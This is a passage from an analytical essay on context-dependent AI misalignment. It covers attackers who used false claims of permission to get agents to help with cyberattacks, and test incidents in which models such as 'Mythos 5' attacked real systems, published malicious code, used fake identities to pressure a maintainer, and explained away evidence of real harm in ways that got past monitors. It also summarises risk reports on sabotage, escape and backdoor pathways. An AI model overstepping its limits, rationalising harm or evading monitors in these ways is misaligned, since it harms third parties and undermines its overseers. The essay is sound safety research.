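Invented scenarios matter more when a user wants the model to misbehave. A real inbox rarely contains both a planned shutdown and a secret affair, but a user can write both into a prompt in a few minutes. Whether the model is only playing a role also matters less, because an email it sends in character still reaches the recipient. However, this is dangerous only if the attacker can set up the scenario in a system where the model's actions have real effects, and gains something they couldn't get by simply asking for it.

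Anyone with developer access can write Panpatil's scenarios in full, including the system prompts. But an understated forecast deceives nobody if its only reader invented the crisis. The forged documents and the influence campaign are more useful to the user, who could try them on real people. Panpatil and colleagues didn't test whether plain requests would have produced the same material. Lu and colleagues' results with persona prompts suggest that a fictional frame can get a user much more than plain questions do. However, Lu and colleagues paired those prompts with explicit harmful questions, so the gain was in harmful compliance.

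An attacker who wants to harm a third party through a model's own actions needs an agent with real tools, usually someone else's, and control over part of what it reads. Outsiders can sometimes get this control. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person who did not own the agent planted instructions in an editable document that it relied on. The agent tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. This shows that an outsider can get an agent to act against third parties, but the instructions were explicit, so it does not show that a story alone would have been enough. Another case in the paper comes closer to showing that, because the agent disabled its own email client in response to a conflict framed as a matter of confidentiality.

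An attacker would gain little from getting a model to commit blackmail. They would have to make the affair and the shutdown believable among the agent's genuine emails, and the resulting threat would serve only the model's survival. An attacker who knew about a real affair could write a threatening letter without the model.

The espionage scenario fits an adversarial user better, because the request came by email, which any stranger can send, and the agent could read plans that a competitor could not. A stranger can't write the agent's mission or change the company's strategy, but the two might already conflict in a way the stranger can use. The newer models in *Narration-of-Thought* also refused most cleanly in this scenario, doing so in all 24 runs.

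The sabotage scenario requires access to a team's internal messages. An insider with that access might be able to spoil the experiment without an agent, although an agent may have wider permissions and would be blamed instead. Similarly, whoever writes the prompt for an AI judge can usually change the labels directly. An outsider whose text the judge reads might try to insert a claim about consequences, but Lynch and colleagues didn't test this. In the leaking scenario, an outsider who planted signs of a cover-up could in principle obtain documents that no agent would hand over on request. But even though the scenario was designed to encourage disclosure, the 13 models tested leaked information themselves in only 9 of 260 runs.

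The founder in the fraud scenario already has the laptop, the files and the agent, so he doesn't need to invent anything. He gets most of what he wants by asking for it in stages. The objection that the scenario is contrived is weak, because a dishonest person closing a company is an ordinary kind of user.

An attacker can both influence a model and benefit from its misconduct mainly when he can send text to an agent that has access he lacks. Even then, he may not need to invent a scenario that gives the model a motive to misbehave. He could instead lie about who is asking and why, as real attackers have done, which is easier than writing a moral dilemma.

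## False accounts given to capable agents, by attackers and by accident

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was testing defences. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own.

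Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The attackers got into a small number of their targets. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a stolen secret, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, after it had gone on long enough to look suspicious. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts and notified victims.

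Splitting up the work probably helped the attackers as much as the lie did, because it kept most of the evidence against them out of each context. Security firms routinely check servers for known weaknesses, so a model asked only to do that has little reason to doubt the user's story. Anthropic could look across many requests and see a pattern that the model could not.

### A plain claim of permission

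Many attackers seem to need only a much simpler story. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) describes prompt logs that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from attackers' own computers. AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave these logs on the machines where people run them. Some of the attackers used AI to write malware, some to expand criminal campaigns, and others to look for security flaws.

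Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission and the model complied, whichever company had made it. It found no sophisticated encoding or trick prompts. Objections from a model made little difference. One attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the task. Another, who attacked websites by flooding them with traffic, met resistance only after the tools were ready.

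Talos could read these logs only because the attackers had made mistakes, so the most careful attackers are probably missing. The logs also don't reliably show how often attackers succeed, because people whom a model refused at once may have given up and left little behind. Some of the people looking for security flaws may have been telling the truth. Many companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their products, and Biasini considers supporting this work without helping criminals to be the central challenge for safeguards. Honest testers and criminals can describe their work in the same words, and the model usually has no way to check whether the description is true.

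Whether an attacker has deceived the model depends on the request. A false claim of permission to test a server can deceive it, because the test would be fine if the claim were true. But nobody can give permission to rob strangers, so a model that writes software for that purpose is closer to knowingly complying with a harmful request, and the user's claim is only a pretext. We can't tell from prompt logs why the model agreed, because they record what the attackers typed.

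The attackers' skill mattered most after the model had agreed to help. Novices got malicious programs that worked but did little, and couldn't improve them, while experts pushed the models into producing sophisticated tools. In the earlier experiments with personas and invented scenarios, skill helped a user find a context in which the model would misbehave. If one sentence is enough to set up such a context, skill mainly affects how much harm each success does.

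### Test models that attacked real systems

Testers can give a model a false account by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information, called a flag, from a fictional target. The testers told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

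| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into neighbouring systems after its assigned target shut down | Other competitors' targets in a replica of the internet |
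| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its own target unreachable, then entered an outsider's machine and collected login details | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30, 2026. The search missed some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This larger search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

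The four incidents involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of those runs. Seven in 481 million is a tiny share, but most of the transcripts did not combine a difficult hacking task with an open connection, so we can infer little from it about how a model behaves when they do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) combined the two in a separate test, and Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs.

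In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when doing so could cause harm.

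The false account may still have contributed. In its August post on alignment and security, Anthropic suggested that telling Claude it had no internet access may have led it to question whether the systems it found were real. The company now asks testers to state limits as instructions, such as not to access the internet, rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the model unexpectedly finds a connection, whereas a false claim gives it a reason to think the connection is fake.

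Some of the models also had no easy way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command didn't work, and the model tried seven more times during the run. When researchers replayed the research model's run from the point where its target disappeared and offered it a way to quit without penalty, it quit within four turns every time. A developer can therefore prevent some attacks by letting the model report that a task can't be done.

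An attacker could imitate this situation by telling the model that a real company is the target of an exercise. The attacker would not have to persuade the model that crime is acceptable, because the exercise would call for attacking the target.

### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

If Mythos 5 was simply deceived, it should have increasingly doubted that it was in a simulation as it saw signs of the real internet. Anthropic tested this by showing individual results from the run, without the surrounding context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such a sign only three times, in about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it ignored the question of whether they were real.

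The model could evidently recognise the evidence, so something in the longer context changed how it interpreted that evidence. Possible causes include the false statement at the start and the model's own earlier actions. When researchers paused the run and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers shortly after it had decided to publish the package. That share fell to about 15% within about 200 further actions and later almost to zero, although the model was still encountering evidence that the internet was real.

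In some answers, Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm. When the researchers asked why it was continuing anyway, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

The research model showed a milder version of the same bias. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% for the model in the original run. The model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it, but this may have been luck. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

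Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. When the researchers then asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that it had none. It had inferred permission from the company's name and from being able to reach the website.

### A target that nobody had called simulated

The AISI test is a cleaner case because the testers had deliberately connected the models to the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge across seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

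In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The testers had never mentioned the maintainer. Mythos 5 had found the project by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and decided that it belonged to the exercise. The model attacked the developers even though it had reasoned that GitHub was probably real, according to a passage quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

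In some runs, the testers did mislead the agent in another way, with a faulty prompt that made it believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its limits. But UK AISI notes that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended.

Mythos 5 also misled itself through its own notes. When a model's record of a long task grows too large for its context, the model writes a summary and continues from that, a process called *compaction*. In its summary, Mythos 5 referred to real people as "personas" and described parts of the real environment as simulated. When it resumed work, these guesses were part of its context and looked like established facts.

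### Correcting the account

AISI described a follow-up investigation in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The full results are in a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The researchers tested whether the model would stop if its notes were accurate:

1. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced the misleading descriptions with neutral ones.
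2. They added up to sixteen corrections. These included statements that the maintainer was unconnected with the exercise and that an attack would affect real people.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI model simulated the replies from the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the limits of the task.

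After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet with all sixteen corrections, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the model may not have submitted malicious code every time.

They then added a section that declared the maintainer off limits and explicitly ordered the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming after a direct order, but the order worked better than the sixteen corrections, which had no effect.

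Anthropic had tried similar changes in its own incidents, and the table shows both sets of results. The percentages for Opus 4.7 include cases where it only read the company's public pages. For Mythos 5, "stopped" means that it immediately quit what it was doing.

| Model and incident | What researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, malicious package | Signs that the internet was real | Almost no change in its actions |
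| Mythos 5, malicious package | A flat statement that the system was live on the public internet | Never continued by the original route; 22% of runs looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5, malicious package | A reminder of the limits, just before its next action | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5, malicious package | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |
| Opus 4.7, real company | A record showing an established business | Approached the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
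| Opus 4.7, real company | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Approached it in 23% of runs |
| Opus 4.7, real company | A note from the operator forbidding access | Approached it in 0% of runs |
| Mythos 5, AISI test | Sixteen corrections | Continued in 25 of 25 runs |
| Mythos 5, AISI test | The corrections and an order not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference, but information about permission did. Its false belief that it was authorised therefore seems to have affected its behaviour, even though it had little basis for that belief and never tried to check it.

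The results for Mythos 5 seem to conflict. In Anthropic's experiment, the original route failed after one clear statement that the system was real, while AISI's sixteen corrections did not stop the attack. The difference may come from when the model read the corrections and how long the researchers followed it afterward. Anthropic's statement appeared in the latest result, just before the model chose its next action, and the researchers followed the model for only a few turns. AISI put its corrections in a long summary and followed the model for up to 50 turns. Anthropic's reminders also lost much of their effect within three turns, so a model might accept a correction at first and then return to its plan.

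### Whether the simulation explains the result

All these replays were simulations, so Mythos 5 might have ignored the corrections because it correctly judged that no real maintainer was involved. Järviniemi and colleagues checked its written reasoning and found that in only 9% of runs it considered whether its tool results were simulated. The model may not have written down all its suspicions, but the low rate makes it unlikely that they explain all 25 attacks. Such suspicions were so common in GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, that the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident.

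The model also answered questions in one situation and acted in another, so its answer that the attack would harm someone doesn't prove that it was considering that harm while attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may work better when it answers direct questions than when it carries out a long task. Similarly, in the reward-hacking experiments described earlier, safety training fixed behaviour in chats but left much of the misalignment in agentic tasks. A tester who only asked Mythos 5 about ethics could wrongly conclude that it would also behave well as an agent.

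Mythos 5 was one of several models with a gap between answers and actions. Six of seven models in the main comparison often continued attacking in situations where they said this would cause harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

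### Deceived models and convenient stories

Suppose someone tells the pub's chatbot that the quiz took place last night, but the chatbot can see tonight's answer sheets still coming in. If it has no reason to think the sheets matter, it has been deceived, and telling it the truth should stop it from posting the answers. If it decides that they must be practice sheets because that lets it do what the user asked, it has accepted a convenient story. Correcting that story may not help, since the chatbot can find another.

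Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning. They collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it argued that the environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, which was the correct year. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

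Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so inability alone doesn't explain this. Its stated beliefs also changed without good reason. In the runs with all sixteen corrections, it said more often as the attack went on that the maintainer was simulated. Another model judged that the evidence Mythos 5 had gathered in the meantime counted against this in 18 of the 25 runs, and supported a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in only one.

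"Motivated" may still be too strong a word. A language model continues the text it is given, and after hundreds of steps, much of that text consists of its own plans and excuses. This could bias its conclusions towards whatever it was already doing, even if it has no separate drive to finish the task. The fading effect of Anthropic's reminders fits this explanation. So do the one-sided errors, because a model that continues on its earlier course will make mistakes that favour that course.

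To separate the two explanations, researchers could start a model on a cautious course and then give it strong evidence that its target is allowed. If the model invented reasons to stay cautious, momentum would be the better explanation. If it quickly accepted the evidence and went ahead, a bias towards completing the task would be more likely.

Some of Anthropic's results are hard to explain by momentum alone. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told its reply was a private note and 13% otherwise, which suggests that it adjusted its answers to the audience. Anthropic also used interpretability tools to look for doubts the model had not written down. In 19% of the actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, one tool produced a description indicating that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool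 can produce false descriptions.

The source of the bias is also uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish their tasks. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training transcripts. If the rewards were directly encouraging it, we would expect it to become more common as training went on, but it did not. Adding more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

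The evidence about recklessness is better. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to complete its tasks. Neither the version from before this training nor several of the company's released models misbehaved as much. This agrees with MacDiarmid and colleagues' results on reward hacking, though Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause of the incidents.

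A model that accepts convenient stories would be easier to fool, because an attacker would not need a detailed or consistent lie and the model might explain away evidence against it. This may partly explain why a plain claim of permission worked so often in the Talos logs, but the models may also have been too trusting, or have complied whether or not the claim was true. Nobody has replayed those conversations, or the 2025 espionage campaign, with the lie corrected to see how many of the attackers' successes depended on it.

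### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges to test whether the attack on the maintainer was an isolated event. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task's limits.

| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
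| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's mainly cited the attack being harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave differently if the target were easier or an attacker removed the obstacles. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because most of its runs ran out of context before they were due to end.

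The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that the challenge was a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models took for ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra's result may be skewed the other way. In 89% of runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it thought the targets were real.

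The design of the test also made a large difference. In Anthropic's version of the challenge, where the only solution lay outside the permitted limits, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time and Mythos 5 about 80%. The two teams also counted different actions, but models that look almost safe in one set of scenarios can behave much worse in another. An attacker could deliberately choose a task that is impossible within the permitted limits.

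### With the safeguards on

In all the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and actions. Testers switch these off to measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the general release model Fable 5 has such safeguards. Most users therefore can't reach the contexts in which Mythos 5 misbehaved, and its rates of misbehavior in these tests don't apply to ordinary products.

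Anthropic later found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all of the first three of its own incidents, and that the classifiers that supervise autonomous work in Claude Code would have blocked two. The attackers in the Talos logs still got help from commercial tools, but many of their requests were for code or research that also has legitimate uses. A classifier can more easily detect an attack in progress than a false claim about who owns a server. An attacker can also avoid such protections by switching to an uncensored model, as one did in the logs.

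Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package, because they accepted its reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed.

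## How Anthropic's risk reports treat misalignment limited to some contexts

In 2026, Anthropic published several formal estimates of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Misalignment that appears only in some contexts makes these estimates difficult, because the company has to rate the danger of behaviour that its tests may never have triggered.

### The February report on Opus 4.6

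Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Sabotage here means that a model, acting on its own, uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Falsifying the results of safety research would be one example. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

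Most of the argument concerns *coherent misaligned goals*, which a model would pursue across a wide range of ordinary interactions while trying to hide them. Anthropic distinguishes these from context-dependent misalignment, in which the model neither pursues nor hides its goal outside a narrow set of interactions. Almost any broad sample of a model's behaviour is informative about coherent goals, because the model has many chances to reveal them, but testers can detect a context-dependent goal only if they try the right context.

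Anthropic accepts that its case against context-dependent misalignment is "somewhat weaker" and depends more on which scenarios it tests. It argues that any dangerous forms are uncommon, but it knows of no way to rule out that an untested scenario would bring out a new one. The rest of its analysis therefore assumes that rare, undiscovered forms may exist, including in settings that matter for sabotage.

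Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks studying Opus 4.6. Anthropic thinks they would probably have found a coherent goal that was active in many contexts, but does not think they would have found misalignment that was inactive in the contexts they studied.

The best evidence in Anthropic's favour comes from audits of models it had deliberately made worse. Its automated audit rated all four models misaligned through reward hacking as less aligned than comparison models, even though their bad behaviour varied across settings. In another exercise, Anthropic used system prompts to instruct 10 models to behave oddly, and the audit found the odd behaviour in 7 of them. However, these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic expects narrowly targeted behaviour, such as a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, to be especially hard to catch.

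The tests found some contexts in which Opus 4.6 behaved worse. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, it was more susceptible to misuse and sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to people trying to develop chemical weapons. In a test with several AI agents, it was more willing than earlier models to deceive the others when instructed to single-mindedly pursue a narrow objective. A developer can create either context without knowing any secret trigger. Because Anthropic has published these findings, an attacker also knows which contexts to try first.

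### Why rare failures are harder to dismiss

Anthropic describes eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. For each, it estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the hardest action would be. It then rates how much protection comes from the model's lack of harmful tendencies and how much from monitoring and related safeguards.

| Pathway | Frequency needed | Complexity | Protection from the model's tendencies | Protection from monitoring |
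|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing poor work across much safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging particular safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting code backdoors for future models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning future models' training data | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Escaping and operating independently | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
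| Running unauthorised copies inside Anthropic | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

The model's good behaviour in tests gives strong protection against both high-frequency pathways but only moderate protection against the three low-frequency ones, as we would expect if the tests may have missed rare misalignment. A model that did bad safety research once in 100,000 tasks would hardly affect the field, but one backdoor in the right piece of code might be enough to cause serious harm.

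For the low-frequency pathways, Anthropic therefore relies more on the difficulty of the task. Opus 4.6 made errors often enough that it would probably have bungled a long, complicated plan. In a test where it had to complete a hidden side task while a monitor read its reasoning, it succeeded only 18% of the time. This argument weakens as models improve, and it assumes that the model has to devise the plan. Anthropic concedes that someone who poisoned the training data could include detailed instructions, although the model would still have to adapt when something unexpected happened. The same should apply to instructions in a prompt.

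### Attackers in the February report

Anthropic limits the February report to threats caused largely by the model's own actions and leaves out those in which intentional harm by humans plays a central part. The report therefore doesn't cover a user who jailbreaks Claude to attack a company.

The boundary is less clear for induced misalignment. If the pub quiz contestant who asked for a quizmaster with a grudge only wanted jokes, the harm came from the model, and a similar case with catastrophic harm would be in scope. If he hoped the chatbot would cheat, his intention might be central enough to exclude such a case. Testing the chatbot would not distinguish between these possibilities, because the prompt and the chatbot's action are the same in both.

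The report still contains evidence about attackers, because it reproduces findings on misuse from the model's system card. One finding concerns *prefill*, a feature that let developers using earlier Claude models write the beginning of the model's reply and have the model continue from there. Prefill had harmless uses, such as setting the format of an answer, but it also let an attacker write an opening in which the model had already agreed to a harmful request. Anthropic calls prefill a significant avenue for misuse in earlier models and removed it for Opus 4.6.

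That change reduced the set of reachable contexts without requiring a change to the model. If Opus 4.6 would have continued a harmful reply that someone else had begun, it presumably still would, but developers can no longer start its replies. Removing contexts can lower m\*, the attacker's best chance on a single try, but can't raise it.

Developers can still give the model a false record of earlier turns in which it appears to have cooperated with misuse. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 is less vulnerable to this than other models but not immune. Preventing this would be harder because developers often have legitimate reasons to supply past turns, such as when a customer resumes an earlier conversation.

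Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of the model for sabotage more closely than its customers' use. An automated monitor checked at least 10% of the prompts that most internal users sent through Claude Code. For outside users, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond ordinary channels for reporting problems. Its separate safeguards against misuse check for harmful requests, so they may miss a model that misbehaves without being asked.

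### The August formula

The company-wide February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called its first threat model "sabotage". In the August edition, the corresponding part has the broader title "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" and mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, as of July 15, 2026.

The new definition of misalignment, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, applies to a single computation that a model performs in a given context. The computation is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

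1. A reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.
2. It influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

On this definition, the same model can be misaligned in one conversation and not in the next, whoever wrote the prompts.

Anthropic then divides the total risk, meaning the catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned computations after safeguards have done their work. With R for risk, we can write the division as

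R = R(covered) + R(other pathways) + R(engineered).

The first two terms are for misalignment that emerges naturally, without anyone intending it. It counts as covered if the harm would come through one of eight pathways, which are nearly the same as in February. The third term is for misalignment that a person or an AI creates on purpose. Covered risk has three parts:

R(covered) = R(known) + R(unknown pervasive) + R(unknown context-dependent).

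Each part is in turn a product of three factors:

probability that this misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

As Mowshowitz points out, these equations are accounting identities. They are true by definition, so any conclusion drawn from them depends on the values Anthropic gives the terms, which it expresses in words instead of numbers.

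| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Anthropic also rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low. It claims that pervasive misalignment very probably doesn't exist. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, which could be true even if several forms exist. It is less confident in this claim, and lists among the report's limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true but finds the arguments for it weak, because they rely mostly on the company's experience.

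These judgements would put covered risk at "very low". Anthropic instead rated it "low", up from its previous "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the rise to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic gave the same reason in its later documentation for Mythos 5.1, citing increased uncertainty.

### What counts as context-dependent

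The February and August reports distinguish pervasive from context-dependent misalignment differently. The February report used a model's behavior in other situations, and a model that hid its goal in those situations did not count as context-dependent. In the August report, according to Mowshowitz's paraphrase, misalignment is pervasive if it occurs over a broad enough range of inputs that we would expect it to appear during training or evaluation. It is context-dependent if it occurs under conditions narrow enough that testers could plausibly have missed it.

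Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test and pursues a harmful goal whenever it is confident it is in real use. The February definition would not count this as context-dependent misalignment, because the model is hiding its goal, but the August definition might, because the tests would miss it. Mowshowitz raises this case as an objection to the whole division, and argues that context-dependent misalignment may be as dangerous as the pervasive kind, or more so.

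The objection is a good one for a model that can recognise tests, but weaker for the accidental gaps in training described in earlier sections, where a model behaves badly in some format or type of task without any strategy. Those gaps are less dangerous in ordinary use. The August definition still describes them usefully from an attacker's point of view, because attackers hope to find contexts that testers plausibly missed.

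### Where a user who steers the model belongs

None of the report's eight main claims mentions a user who deliberately prompts a model into misbehaving. We have to infer from the definitions which claim would cover such a user, and that depends on the harm.

| What the user brings about | Where it would fall |
|---|---|
| Help with a biological or chemical weapon | A separate threat model for such weapons |
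| A cyberattack on an ordinary company | None of the three main threat models |
| An agent that sabotages AI research or government decisions | Misalignment, but the term is unclear |
| Harm by a model that the user has fully deceived | Probably not misalignment |

The report's other main threat model is the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyber risks are not among the three, and understands that they were left out because they are not catastrophic enough on their own. When a model has been deceived, he reads the definition as excluding behavior that results from honest mistakes or a lack of information. Mythos 5's attack in the AISI test would be harder to exclude on that ground, because correcting the model's account of the situation did not stop the attack.

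The third row is the hardest to classify. If a user's prompt leads an agent to sabotage a project, the computation meets the definition of misalignment, but whether it is natural or engineered depends on what "engineered" applies to. The tendency to misbehave in that context came from training, and nobody put it there on purpose, which suggests that the misalignment is natural. But the definition applies to a computation in a context, not to a lasting tendency, and the user deliberately created the context, so the misalignment could also count as engineered.

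Neither reading fits the arguments for low risk very well. The argument for rating engineered misalignment as low risk is that inserting a capable backdoor into a model without being detected would be hard, and few people would have a motive to do it. A user who only writes prompts doesn't need to insert anything, and earlier sections give many examples of people with a motive.

If we count the case as natural, only the expected harm term changes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous context-dependent behaviour exists. If it does, it would do one unit of harm in ordinary use, and safeguards would fail to prevent 20% of that harm. The risk is 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.02 units. In the worked example at the beginning, 1,000 informed users raised the number of failures from 50 to 550. If each failure did the same harm and safeguards worked equally well, those users would raise the risk from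 0.02 to 0.22 units. The formula still holds, but an estimate based on ordinary traffic would be too low by a factor of eleven.

Safeguards might also work less well against outside attackers. Anthropic expects to prevent most harm from misalignment in internal use partly because a model would probably need many attempts, and monitors would be likely to notice at least one. An outside attacker who already knows the context where the model misbehaves may need only a few attempts, and he makes them where sabotage monitoring is thinnest. For external use, Anthropic claims only that catastrophic harm is less likely than from internal use and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It argues that outsiders make less use of the models and use them more conservatively. This is a reasonable description of ordinary customers, but an attacker can use the models recklessly.

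The strongest argument on Anthropic's side is that most attackers can't reach the most dangerous contexts. A model needs access to research systems to sabotage AI research, and a stranger can't give it that access. The attackers to worry about here are therefore insiders and people who can plant text where an internal agent will read it. The formula would be clearer if it included a separate term for these attackers.

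### Outside review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of this part of the August report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither. METR made small changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions.

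Reviewers working only from a document can check whether its claims support its conclusion, but finding a context that Anthropic's testers missed would require access to the models and time to attack them. This limitation matters most for context-dependent misalignment, where the argument depends on the choice of scenarios. The reviewers began before Anthropic announced a new arrangement with independent evaluators, and they had less access to information than that arrangement describes. They expect future reviews to have different terms. METR (2026) had received an unredacted version of the February report for its review.

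### Spread from one instance to others

Many copies of a model, or *instances*, usually run at once, each with its own context. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that misalignment that appears in only one instance may spread to others. Redwood, an AI safety research group, considers such spread the most plausible near-term way for an AI system to become consistently hostile to its developers' aims, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time.

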